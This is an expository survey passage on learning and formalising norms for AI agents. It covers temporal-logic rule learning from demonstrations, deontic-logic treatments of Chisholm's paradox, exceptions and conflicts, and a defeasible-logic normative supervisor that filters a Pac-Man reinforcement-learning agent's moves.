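Kasenberg and Scheutz could simulate random behaviour because they had a model of the world. Often there is only a record of good behaviour, and the shortest formula that fits it is "true", which allows any behaviour. The strictest formula is no better, since it allows only the recorded runs. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) combines the preferences for short and strict formulas. It sets a maximum size and looks for a formula that fits every example, such that no other fitting formula within the limit is stricter.

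The preference for strictness can again lead the program to forbid too much. If the delivery robot's records show only the detour, "never in the private room and never in the yard" fits them and is stricter than a ban on the room alone, so the program would prefer it. If the program also had a symbol for mud, it would forbid the mud too.

Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 examples of each. The better of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the true one in only 5 cases. They also applied the method to a simulated drone, and one of the resulting formulas was "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". This may be a useful fact about how the drone flies, but the formula doesn't indicate that the drone is obliged to fly that way.

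Adding examples of bad behaviour helps, but usually doesn't narrow the candidates to a single formula. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that for most fragments of linear temporal logic, no finite set of labelled finite runs can rule out every alternative. One of its examples is "eventually p", which no such set can separate from all formulas of the form "p within n steps". Similarly, if the longest record lasts 1,000 steps, the records can't distinguish the prohibition "never enter the room" from "don't enter the room in the first 1,000 steps". A program that prefers shorter formulas will pick "never". That is the sensible result here, but in the cleaning world the same preference contributed to choosing the wrong formula.

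### Training a policy against the formula

*ILCL* compares the demonstrations with runs from trained policies, which is a more demanding comparison than random behaviour. It adopts Kim and colleagues' game between a policy player and a constraint player, but makes the constraint a temporal formula. After each round of training, the constraint player searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many runs as possible from the earlier policies violate.

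The delivery robot's first policy would cut through the private room. "Never in the room" rejects all of those runs and accepts the demonstrated detours, so it gets the top score. The next policy takes the detour, and the search can stop. A ban on the yard is unnecessary because the mud already deters a reward-seeking agent from that route.

The formulas consist of comparisons such as "distance to red above 0.2", joined by logical and temporal operators. A genetic search assembles the formulas, penalizing larger ones, and a separate procedure fits the numbers in them. An automaton built from the formula then gives the policy the memory it needs to follow rules about the order of events.

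The researchers tried the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table gives one learned formula per task. To judge the formula apart from the policy, they looked only at runs that satisfied the learned formula and counted how many broke the true one. A reward of 1 equals the demonstrators' reward.

| Task | True rule | Runs breaking the true rule | Reward |
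|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with colours to avoid | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation in a fixed order | Visit red, then green, then blue | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg touching the hole once it tilts far enough, and touching the gripper's jaw until it is fully in | 11.2% | 0.95 |

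The first formula shows what a reader can gain from the written form. The true rule is

(always far from red) and (far from blue until at green),

while the learned one is

((always far from red) and far from blue) until at green.

The two rules use almost the same distances, but their brackets are in different places. If the agent starts away from green, both rules ban red for the whole run. If it starts at green, the learned "until" is satisfied at once and red is no longer banned. The formula for the second task has a similar gap, because an agent that starts at red satisfies it without visiting green or blue. An attentive auditor can find both loopholes by reading the formulas, which would be very hard to do with a neural network. Demonstrations that never start in those places can't reveal the loopholes.

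The policies did less well than the formulas. In the training environments, their violation rate reached 32.5 per cent on the first navigation task, which the researchers report as 50.4 per cent lower than the rate of the best of five rival methods. One rival, Kim and colleagues' original algorithm, earned high rewards on wiping and peg insertion by breaking the rules, because its constraints cannot express an order of events. In new environments, all the rivals broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except one that had a modest violation rate at wiping but often got stuck at the starting point.

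*ILCL* had the lowest violation rates there too, but on peg insertion its rate was still 63.3 per cent. The training holes tilted by at most 10 degrees and the new ones by 45 or 90. The researchers point out that a single bad time step makes a whole run count as a violation, and that the violations were small. They also blame the training procedure, which turns the formula's absolute rule into a penalty with an adjustable weight that a high reward can outweigh. An auditor who read the peg formula would understand the demonstrators' rule fairly accurately, but most of the robot's runs broke it, if only briefly.

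The researchers also had a real robot arm insert a peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after four hours of training for each angle. The arm succeeded, but the researchers report no success rate.

An auditor can find out what a trained policy does by recording its behavior instead of the demonstrator's. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) does something similar by learning formulas that separate the desirable from the undesirable strategies of reward-trained agents.

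Moving the bracket in the navigation formula would correct the text, but the agent would need retraining before its behaviour changed. A planner that consults the rules each time it acts avoids this delay. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) describes one for a simulated robot that stacks blocks. The system learns rules from good and bad examples, and these rules describe objects and their relations without temporal operators. The training examples covered stone on the first level, brick on the second and glass on the third. The researchers then added a rule by hand that wood goes on the fourth, and with enough examples the robot could build the taller towers. This tested an edit on a small scale, although people had to supply the vocabulary and choose which concepts the system should learn.

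Borys and Stepanova also found that the robot could reach its goal more often than its learned rules matched the true ones, so success at a task is weak evidence that the learned rules are right.

### Asking a person about the difference

When several formulas fit, a person can choose between them by judging behaviour, without reading any logic. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, developed a program that lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the runs labelled so far. It takes one of the shortest as its hypothesis, picks a rival, and constructs a run that one of the two allows and the other forbids. The person labels the run as acceptable or unacceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking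 the person.

In their example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another. At one stage the program's hypothesis requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. A rival hypothesis also bans a second pickup in between. The program presents the sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" to the user, who rejects it, so the program adopts the rival. It reached the right formula after 16 labelled runs with a hint that objects should be delivered after a pickup, and after 20 without the hint.

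Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, five times each. When it compared its hypothesis with every rival, all 180 runs ended with a formula equivalent to the target. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it could request them for any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could request them only for sequences possible in one of four simulated environments. Both figures include an initial random sample. The program succeeded less often when it considered only three rivals at a time. With the least successful ordering of rivals, it found the target in 64 of 100 runs when it could request labels for any sequence, and in 40 of 80 runs in the simulated environments.

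Random checks were a poor substitute for well-chosen questions. The shortlisted version had produced 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. Sixty random test runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. An auditor who checks a rule against a sample of ordinary behaviour could easily miss such an error.

The perfect score came from tests in which the teacher was a program that always answered correctly, and Roy and Huang leave a study with people to future work. They also assumed that the size of the target was known to within one symbol. In one run, allowing formulas of up to nine symbols generated 31.4 million candidates and took 3.4 gigabytes of memory, and the delivery robot's norm base would need many more symbols. "Equivalent" also means equivalent in the environment at hand. In a simulated taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" counts as the same rule as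 "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver", because a passenger there can't be delivered without being picked up first. As with the vacuum cleaner, the difference would matter only in a different environment.

### Fire alarms and late parcels

All the temporal-logic methods can include an exception as a condition in the formula, as in "always (in the room → alarm sounding)". Whether they find the exception depends on how they treat the one record in which the robot entered the room during an alarm.

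In *ILCL*, a formula scores zero if a single demonstration breaks it. That one record eliminates "never in the room" and favours the version with the exception, provided that the alarm is among the features. If it isn't, the program cannot correctly state the prohibition. By contrast, in Kasenberg and Scheutz's program a brief entry adds only a little to the violation cost, so the shorter formula without the exception can stay on the list, and the designers may well choose it.

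Allowing for errors in the record makes it even easier for the learned rule to lose an exception. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors by accepting a formula if it fits some version of each record with at most k facts changed. This brought the learned formulas closer to the true ones when records were unreliable. But suppose k is 1 and the robot was in the room for a single step. Deleting "in the room" from that step makes the record fit "never in the room", which is shorter than the rule with the exception. The program would then choose the shorter rule and treat a legitimate entry as a sensor fault.

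Roy and Huang's program can ask whether a run is allowed. The formulas with and without the exception disagree about a run in which the robot enters during an alarm, so asking about that run is a natural way to decide between them. The program still needs a label for the alarm and enough symbols to write the exception.

None of these methods can explicitly represent a conflict between norms. Suppose the robot must deliver urgent parcels by noon and stay out of the private room, and one day the only remaining route leads through the room. Joining the two norms with "and" gives a formula that no available behaviour satisfies. If the demonstrator stays out and delivers late, the deadline scores zero in *ILCL*, even if the demonstrator met it on every other day. Roy and Huang's program could learn "by noon, unless the only route leads through the room", but that formula would not show that two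 norms had clashed and one had taken priority.

Violation cost settles conflicts between rules by counting time steps. If crossing the room takes 3 steps and waiting for another route makes the parcel 60 steps late, crossing the room has the lower violation cost. But the robot's norm base ranks the rule against crossing the room above the deadline, and a count of time steps cannot represent that priority.

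## How deontic logics represent exceptions, conflicts and duties after a violation

The delivery robot's norm base contains an exception, a contrary-to-duty obligation and a priority between two norms that can clash. Deontic logic, which McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, has struggled with all three. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that logicians still use to test new systems:

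- A. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
- B. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- C. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- D. He doesn't go.

The situation is ordinary. If Jones is staying at home, a message that he is on his way would only stop the neighbours from looking for help elsewhere. The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, so a good formal version should preserve both properties. C is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the robot's duty to report.

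### One set of ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic compares the actual world with a set of ideal worlds, in which everyone does everything they ought to. O p is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, and the logic requires that there be at least one. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most natural translation is:

- A. O g
- B. O(g → t)
- C. not-g → O not-t
- D. not-g

By A, Jones goes in every ideal world. By B, he tells the neighbours in every ideal world in which he goes. He therefore tells them in every ideal world, which gives O t. But C and D together give O not-t. Jones would have to both tell the neighbours and not tell them in some ideal world, so the four formulas are inconsistent.

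The translation puts the O in front of the whole conditional in B and inside it in C. Giving B and C the same form removes the contradiction but makes one sentence redundant. If B becomes g → O t, it follows from D, because this logic counts any conditional with a false first half as true. D then also implies that if Jones goes, he ought to burn the neighbours' house down. If C becomes O(not-g → not-t), it follows from A, because Jones goes in every ideal world and the conditional is therefore true in all of them. But A also implies O(not-g → t), which requires the opposite if Jones stays at home.

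The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same results for a broken promise, along with another odd one. If someone ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise because they won't, it follows that they ought to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

A stricter conditional avoids the redundancy. The lecture handout *Dyadic Standard Deontic Logic*, by Van der Torre, Parent and Sun, writes B as "necessarily, if g then O t" and treats C the same way. The four formulas are then consistent and independent, but they no longer imply that Jones would ideally both go and tell.

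Standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicts either, for a simpler reason. When the robot's only route to an urgent delivery leads through the private room, no world satisfies both the deadline and the prohibition, so no world is ideal. This is a contradiction because the logic requires at least one ideal world. Dropping that requirement removes the contradiction but makes everything obligatory, even destroying the parcel, because an act is obligatory if it happens in every ideal world, and this is trivially true when there are none.

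This logic also fails to handle exceptions, because it treats "the robot may enter" as just the denial of "the robot must not enter". An explicit permission therefore contradicts the prohibition it should override. Even a single, unproblematic norm has strange consequences. A duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, which is known as Ross's paradox. The course notes *More Problems with Normative Conditionals* describe examples like Chisholm's as the usual "deathblow" to the system.

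### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic replaces the single set of ideal worlds with a ranking. O(p | q), "p is obligatory given q", is true if p holds in all the best worlds in which q holds. O p without a condition means that p holds in the best worlds overall. For Chisholm's sentences, van der Torre and colleagues give this ranking:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? | Sentences he violates |
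|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | Yes | No | B |
| 3 | No | No | A |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes | A and C |

Jones goes in the best world overall, so sentence A, O g, is true. Of the two worlds where he goes, the better is the one where he tells them, so B, O(t | g), is true. Of the two where he stays at home, the better is the one where he keeps quiet, so C, O(not-t | not-g), is true. D means only that the actual world is third or fourth in the table. The four sentences are therefore consistent.

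The four statements are also independent. Swapping the first two worlds makes only B false, and swapping the last two makes only C false. Moving the third world to the top makes only A false, because Jones would then ideally stay at home and keep quiet. Only D is false if the actual world is one in which he goes. The ranking can also represent further duties. If Jones stays at home but tells them he is coming, he should presumably apologise afterwards, so the fourth world splits into a better one with an apology and a worse one without.

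In this logic, a conditional obligation may no longer hold when another condition is added. O(q | p) doesn't imply O(q | p and r), because the best worlds where p and r both hold may differ from the best worlds where p holds. Rules can therefore have exceptions, so the designers of the delivery robot could write both O(not in the room) and P(in the room | alarm) without contradiction.

But the designers would also get a rule against alarms, which they did not ask for. Entry is permitted during an alarm only if at least one of the best alarm worlds has the robot in the room. The general prohibition is true only if no world with the robot in the room is among the best overall, so that alarm world must rank below the top. Since it is as good as any other alarm world, they must all rank below the top, and O(no alarm) comes out true. The alarm then counts as something that has gone wrong, like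 Jones's staying at home. The designers can avoid this by writing the prohibition as O(not in the room | no alarm), which puts the exception back inside the rule, as in the temporal formula.

Two contradictory obligations cannot both hold under the same condition unless that condition is impossible. When norms with different conditions conflict, the ranking determines which one applies. If the designers rank a late parcel as better than a trip through the private room, the robot ought to stay out of the room even when the only route leads through it. A reader who compares the formulas can see that the deadline applies to urgent parcels in general but not when this is the only route. But no formula shows that the robot has failed to meet an obligation.

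A ranking of four worlds fits in a table, but each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of worlds, so the ranking quickly becomes too long to read. An auditor would have to work from the conditional formulas and leave the ranking to software.

### Norms as a list of pairs

Both systems treat "Jones ought to go" as a statement that is true or false. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld's 2023 dissertation, mentions an old worry about this. An order such as "Stay out of that room" is neither true nor false, although a colleague's report that the room is off limits is one or the other. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, accommodates this distinction. It stores each norm as a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is obligatory", without assigning the pair a truth value. It only derives the obligations that the pairs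 produce from a given set of facts.

In the simplest version, the program takes the facts and everything that follows from them, finds every pair whose first half is among them, and collects the second halves with their consequences:

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here G is the list of norms and A is the set of facts. Cn adds logical consequences, and G(X) stands for the second halves of all pairs whose first halves are in X. This definition is equivalent to three rules for deriving new pairs. The first rule strengthens the first half of a pair, so (a, x) gives (a and b, x). The second weakens the second half, so (a, x) gives (a, y) if y follows from x. The third combines two pairs with the same first half, so (a, x) and (a, y) give (a, x and y). A more powerful version also reuses outputs as inputs, so (a, x) and (a and x, y) give (a, y).

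Chisholm's first three sentences become the norms (always, g), (g, t) and (not-g, not-t), where g means that Jones goes and t means that he tells. The fourth sentence, not-g, goes in as a fact. With no facts, the more powerful version produces g and then t, so Jones ought to go and tell. With the fact not-g, it produces g, t and not-t, which repeats the old contradiction between t and not-t.

Makinson and van der Torre addressed this in a follow-up paper by requiring the output to be consistent with the facts. The program finds the largest sets of pairs that satisfy this constraint. Since Jones isn't going, it has to set aside (always, g), and the remaining pairs produce not-t, which means Jones ought to keep quiet. His original duty stays on the list for the next occasion.

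Exceptions have to be added explicitly here, because the strengthening rule makes "never in the room" apply even during a fire alarm. The designers can add "no alarm" to the first half of the pair, or keep a separate list of permissions that override obligations. When norms conflict, there may be several largest consistent sets of norms. For the robot with the urgent parcel, one set would contain the deadline and another the prohibition. Someone has to decide whether to accept only what follows from every set, or to rank the norms so that one set takes priority.

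An auditor would probably find a list of norms the easiest form to read, because each entry states one norm much as a person would phrase it. Deleting an entry removes that norm without changing the text of the others. But the list doesn't show which entries the program will set aside in a given situation.

### Norms as penalties on possible answers

Answer-set programming has fast, well-tested software. A programmer writes rules, and a solver finds the sets of facts, called answer sets, that satisfy them. The programmer can also add weak constraints, which an answer set may break. Each has a weight and a level, and the solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses weak constraints to express norms.

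Every program starts with a common core. For each action, the solver guesses whether the action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent takes it. The core rejects answers in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, in which the agent omits an obligatory action, or in which it takes a forbidden one. A small cost at the lowest level discourages the solver from inventing norms. A conditional obligation to do o then takes the form

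:~ -O(o), condition. [w:l]

which means that an answer pays w at level l if the condition holds and o isn't obligatory in it.

Hatschka and colleagues classify Chisholm's paradox but don't encode it in their article, though their templates fit it easily. Suppose A, B and C each carry a penalty of 1 at level 2. An answer incurs the penalty for A if going isn't obligatory, for B if Jones goes and telling isn't obligatory, and for C if he stays at home and telling isn't forbidden. If Jones is free to choose, the answer with the lowest total penalty has him go and tell. If the programmer adds D, that Jones stays at home, as a fact, the solver can't declare going obligatory, because the core rejects answers in which Jones omits an obligatory action. The best answer then incurs the penalty for A but avoids the one for C by declaring telling forbidden. Jones should therefore keep quiet, as in input/output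 logic.

The answer doesn't list his duty to go, though, and his violation appears only as a penalty of 1. If he stays at home and phones the neighbours anyway, the core also rejects "telling is forbidden", and the best answer contains no norms at all, with a penalty of 2. An auditor would therefore need both the answer and a record of which penalties the solver incurred.

Conflicts between duties work in a similar way. In an example that Hatschka and colleagues call Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to help is at level 3 and the promise is at level 2, so the only optimal answer contains the duty to help. A reader can find this priority in the program and reverse it by changing one number. If several lesser duties together should balance a greater one, the programmer can put all the duties on the same level and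 adjust their weights.

Exceptions have their own template, in which breaking a norm is penalised only if no exception applies. Hatschka and colleagues use the example of a holiday cottage to explain why this template must differ from the one for contrary-to-duty obligations. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. A white fence inland still breaks the first rule, although less badly than a green one, while a fence by the sea breaks no rule. Writing the second rule as "a fence is allowed if it is white" would turn it into an exception, and white fences inland would no longer be prohibited. Adding one exception can also mean editing several norms. Here, the programmer must attach the seaside exception to the rule about colour as well, or a seaside fence will have to be white.

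Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that complicated norm bases can produce large programs. Duties to maintain a condition are also awkward to represent. For example, keeping a child dry requires thinking about the weather as well as not pouring water on the child. They suggest that combining their approach with temporal logic may suit such norms better. Defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules defeat weaker ones, is another option with working software. Some researchers instead represent exceptions as arguments that attack one another.

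### Why "always not" doesn't mean "forbidden"

Temporal logic is attractive here because it has mature tools for checking and training agents. However, translating "the room is forbidden" as "always not in the room" confuses what is forbidden with what happens. If the robot crosses the private room, the formula is false although the prohibition is still in force. Such a formula can also be true when nothing has been forbidden. For example, "always not on the roof" is true if the robot never has a reason to go up there.

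Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, shows that the translation can approve illegal behaviour. His example is a fictional privacy law:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the violation.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

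A company without a court order collects personal and medical information on Monday and destroys the personal information on Tuesday. It has made up for breaking the first rule, but it never had permission to collect personal information, so it has still broken the third. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, about this case, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

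If "forbidden" means "always not", and permission is the absence of a prohibition, then "permitted" means "not always not", which is the same as "eventually". Permission to collect data becomes a prediction that someone will collect it. The third rule becomes two formulas: a company that never collects personal information never collects medical information, and a company that eventually collects personal information eventually collects medical information. The company collected both, so the first formula doesn't apply to it and the second is satisfied. Governatori adds an operator for compensation, and Tuesday's destruction of the information satisfies the formula that uses it. Every formula is therefore true, and a program that checked them would find the company compliant.

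Governatori concedes that this refutes one translation and doesn't prove that temporal logic can't handle the case. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that nobody should have translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They write three formulas that sort every possible course of events into fully compliant, compliant after compensation, or violating. The last of these is

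eventually (no court order and (medical data collected or (personal data collected and never destroyed afterwards)))

and it catches the company. Governatori had anticipated such a solution and called it useless, because people must first work out which behaviour is legal before they can write the formula.

"Useless" is too strong, since a formula that detects every violation is valuable however someone arrived at it. But his objection matters when someone has to correct the rules. Suppose legislators decide that consent is as good as a court order for collecting personal information. In the original law, they need to add only one permission, which the third rule extends to medical information. In the temporal version, an editor has to find and change every "no court order" in all three formulas.

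In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that no other temporal operator would represent obligation better than "always". Suppose a temporal formula stood for "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly those courses of events that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to stand for "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every course of events complies with it and would make the negation true. A course of events that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible. The proof assumes that the negated formula must be true of exactly those courses of events that comply with the negated norm. This is a strong requirement, but one would expect an operator that behaved like "obligatory" to meet it.

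Neufeld and colleagues therefore settle for formulas that describe compliant behaviour, such as "always (if q then p)" for "p is obligatory when q". Their program generates these by checking every combination of labels for norm violations, using defeasible deontic logic, and forbidding the combinations that fail. The resulting formulas reflect exceptions and priorities, because the logic has already applied them, but leave out the reasons for the prohibitions. In an example from Neufeld's dissertation, one rule requires saving electricity when a room is empty, and another defines switching the lights off as saving electricity. The program condenses these to "always not (lights on and room empty)", which leaves out the aim of saving electricity.

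Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious loss. Neufeld and colleagues gave a simulated merchant two norms: stay out of dangerous areas, and negotiate if in one, which means handing the goods to bandits. Under a formula for full compliance, the second norm has no effect, because a merchant who never enters a dangerous area never has to negotiate. But the only way out of the merchant's home area led through danger, so this merchant could never leave. A formula for weak compliance accepts a violation if the merchant then does the second-best thing. Now the first norm has no effect, and the most profitable route went through both dangerous areas when one was avoidable. (The researchers picked the best permitted routes by hand, because the enforcement software wasn't ready.)

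Weak compliance is harmless where paying a penalty makes up for the violation, as it may with a library fine. Neufeld's dissertation contrasts such cases with the gentle murder, in which people ought not to kill, but if they do, they ought to kill gently. An agent should not treat gentle killing as compliance.

### Recording each violation separately

Another approach, proposed by the logician Alan Ross Anderson in 1958, defines obligation by what happens when someone breaks it. Anderson used a constant, v, for the bad outcome, such as a violation or a sanction, and defined O p as "necessarily, if not p, then v". McNamara and Prakken discuss the definition as a way of making explicit that agents can violate norms. Failing to do p makes v true under Anderson's definition, whereas it would contradict the formula "always p".

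With a single v, however, Chisholm's sentences cause the same trouble as before. They imply that v holds in every world where Jones stays at home (by A), goes without telling (by B) or tells (by C and D). These cases cover all the possibilities, so Jones can't avoid v, which contradicts Anderson's assumption that avoiding it is possible.

Giving each norm its own marker solves this. Jones violates A if he doesn't go, B if he goes without telling, and C if he stays at home and tells. The last column of the table of ranked worlds lists these violations. If he stays at home and keeps quiet, he violates only A. In a conflict, every available behaviour triggers at least one marker, which records the norm the agent broke without producing a contradiction.

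In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues credit Anderson as the inspiration for their violation formulas, and they write a separate formula for each exception. The robot's general prohibition becomes "eventually in the room", and its exception becomes "eventually (in the room and alarm sounding)". The auditor can see the permission separately and delete it without rewriting the prohibition. The same notation covers deadlines. A duty to report before the next delivery is violated if a delivery comes after the robot becomes liable to report but before it has reported.

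The markers don't show which violation is worse, so that ranking has to come from something else, such as the levels of an answer-set program or a numerical penalty for each norm.

It is also hard to define a well-behaved notion of obligation in terms of violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) presents a logic in which a norm forbids an act if the act leads to a violation of that norm at every possible next step, and in which obligations have deadlines. In this logic, an obligation to do two things by a deadline doesn't imply an obligation to do each of them. The logic also can't represent two obligations with different deadlines at the same time, such as a report due Friday and an invoice due Monday.

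### Should Jones phone the neighbours?

Suppose Jones is at home and isn't going to help. In the logic of ranked worlds, O t (Jones ought to call to say he is coming) is still true, because in the best worlds he both goes and calls. Constrained input/output logic and the answer-set program both conclude that he ought not to call. An auditor would therefore get conflicting answers from the three systems, even though all three were given the same sentences.

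The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* explains that researchers have tended to split into two camps over this. One accepts factual detachment, the inference from "p" and "if p, then q is obligatory" to "q is obligatory". The other accepts deontic detachment, which requires p to be obligatory rather than true. In the first camp's view, Jones's duties depend on what he actually does, while the second holds that he can't escape a duty to tell by neglecting the duty to go. Accepting both inferences without limits brings back the contradiction.

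With factual detachment, someone who is going to commit a murder acquires a duty to commit it gently, even though they could still choose not to commit it. But without factual detachment, conditional duties seem to have little point, because nobody can ever apply one to the facts.

A common compromise allows factual detachment only when p is true and nobody can change that any more. Jones ought to go and tell while he can still catch the bus, but ought to keep quiet once the last bus has left. Van der Torre and colleagues count this restricted inference as valid in their dyadic logic, so the ranked worlds then agree with the other two systems. The compromise works well for a robot that reports to the front desk after an unlawful entry, since nobody can undo the entry.

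People can still disagree about what counts as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a neighbourhood in which there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs if there are no dogs, and there ought to be signs if there are dogs. The neighbourhood does have dogs, and they could leave tomorrow, but a visitor would want a sign today.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a logic with two kinds of obligation. Ideal obligations depend on what was possible before people decided what to do, while actual obligations also take those decisions as fixed. Someone who has decided to break a promise has an ideal obligation to keep it and not apologise, but an actual obligation to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two should guide action. This is less of a problem for an audit, because the auditor wants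 to know both what the agent should have done and what it should do next.

These choices affect how people and machines behave, so choosing a logic is partly a normative decision. A designer who adopts factual detachment without restrictions takes a position on whether a planned wrong can create new duties, even if nothing in the norm base covers the subject. In a dissertation, Neufeld calls the tools of deontic logic "largely ideologically agnostic" and points out that logicians have used them to model utilitarian theories, Talmudic reasoning and Sanskrit philosophy. This range is a good reason to doubt that the notation favours one set of norms, but it doesn't show that the inference rules are neutral, since two logics can lead from identical norms to different conclusions about Jones's phone call.

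Designers can at least make the choice visible by listing test situations and the answer they expect in each. Hatschka and colleagues built their encoding this way, first deciding the right answers to several puzzles and then writing rules that produced them. They report that leaving out certain puzzles made them overlook important features of norms. The designers of the delivery robot could do the same with a dozen situations, including an alarm, a blocked route and an entry that has already happened. A building manager could then object to an expected answer without knowing any logic.

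## A Pac-Man agent supervised by a theorem prover

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that applies norms to an agent that has already learned to play Pac-Man. The program, called a normative supervisor, keeps the norms outside the agent. Before each move, it works out which moves the norms forbid and removes those moves from the agent's options.

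Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells containing 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which wander at random. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and it loses 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating one of the maze's two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. An agent trained on the score alone learns to eat ghosts, which the researchers' basic norm, "vegan", forbids.

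### Facts, rules and defeaters

The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which consists of facts, rules and a ranking of rules. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless an opposing rule prevents it. A defeater can only block conclusions, which makes it a natural way to write a permission. The ranking, called the superiority relation, specifies which of two opposing rules prevails.

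The theorem prover, a program called SPINdle, can prove by defeasible rules that p is obligatory only if there is a rule that concludes p and whose conditions hold. For every rule that concludes the opposite, either that rule's conditions must not hold or an applicable rule for p must outrank it.

Constitutive norms define one thing as counting as another, which connects abstract norms to moves in the game. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives Pac-Man only a duty to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives a prohibition on eating the blue ghost, although nobody wrote one, and an auditor can trace it back through the definitions.

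### Deriving a permission

A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat one of the two ghosts. Suppose it is the blue one, and the norm base contains four rules:

1. Eating ghosts is forbidden.
2. If eating ghosts is forbidden, eating the blue ghost is forbidden.
3. If eating ghosts is forbidden, eating the orange ghost is forbidden.
4. Eating the blue ghost is permitted.

The first three are defeasible rules, and the fourth is a defeater. Rule 1 has no conditions and nothing opposes it, so eating ghosts is forbidden. This satisfies the condition of rule 3, which is also unopposed, so eating the orange ghost is forbidden. Rule 2 applies too, but rule 4 opposes it. Since rule 2 doesn't outrank rule 4, the prover can't derive a prohibition on eating the blue ghost.

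The designers don't need to rank rule 4 above rule 2, because a defeater blocks any defeasible rule that isn't ranked above it. Ranking rule 2 above rule 4 would restore the prohibition. The delivery robot's fire-alarm exception could also be a defeater, with "alarm sounding" as its condition. Unlike the ranked worlds of dyadic logic, this version wouldn't imply a rule against alarms.

The ranking matters more when two obligations conflict, because two unranked rules block each other and neither obligation holds. With a ranking, the prover derives only the stronger obligation and treats an agent that follows it as fully compliant. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who ought to speed because a dying child is in the car. The prover records no speeding violation, which seems right here, but Neufeld concedes that this may be wrong when the agent's own actions caused the conflict.

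### One step of the game

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3), with the scared blue ghost two cells north at (2, 5) and the scared orange ghost two cells east at (4, 3). The agent's value function rates moving east at 420, north at 400, west at 250, south at 240 and stopping at 230. Without norms, the agent would go east.

1. The supervisor receives the positions, the ghosts' condition and the available moves, and translates them into facts such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)" and "the blue ghost is scared".
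2. Constitutive norms turn positions into relations. A move north would take Pac-Man to (2, 4), one cell from the blue ghost, so that ghost is in range to the north. The orange ghost is in range to the east. The supervisor is cautious and counts a move as eating a ghost if it could turn out that way, whichever way the ghost goes.
3. More constitutive norms pass prohibitions down to moves. Eating the orange ghost is forbidden, and that ghost is scared and in range to the east, so moving east is forbidden. The corresponding rule for north doesn't apply, because eating the blue ghost isn't forbidden.
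4. The supervisor removes east from the list, and the agent takes the most valuable of the remaining moves, which is north.

Without the permission, the supervisor would also remove north, and the agent would go west. The norms thus determine which moves are available, and the agent uses the value function to choose among them.

The check is quick. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) reports that the prover rarely handled more than 50 rules in the vegan game, and took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most.

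### When no move complies

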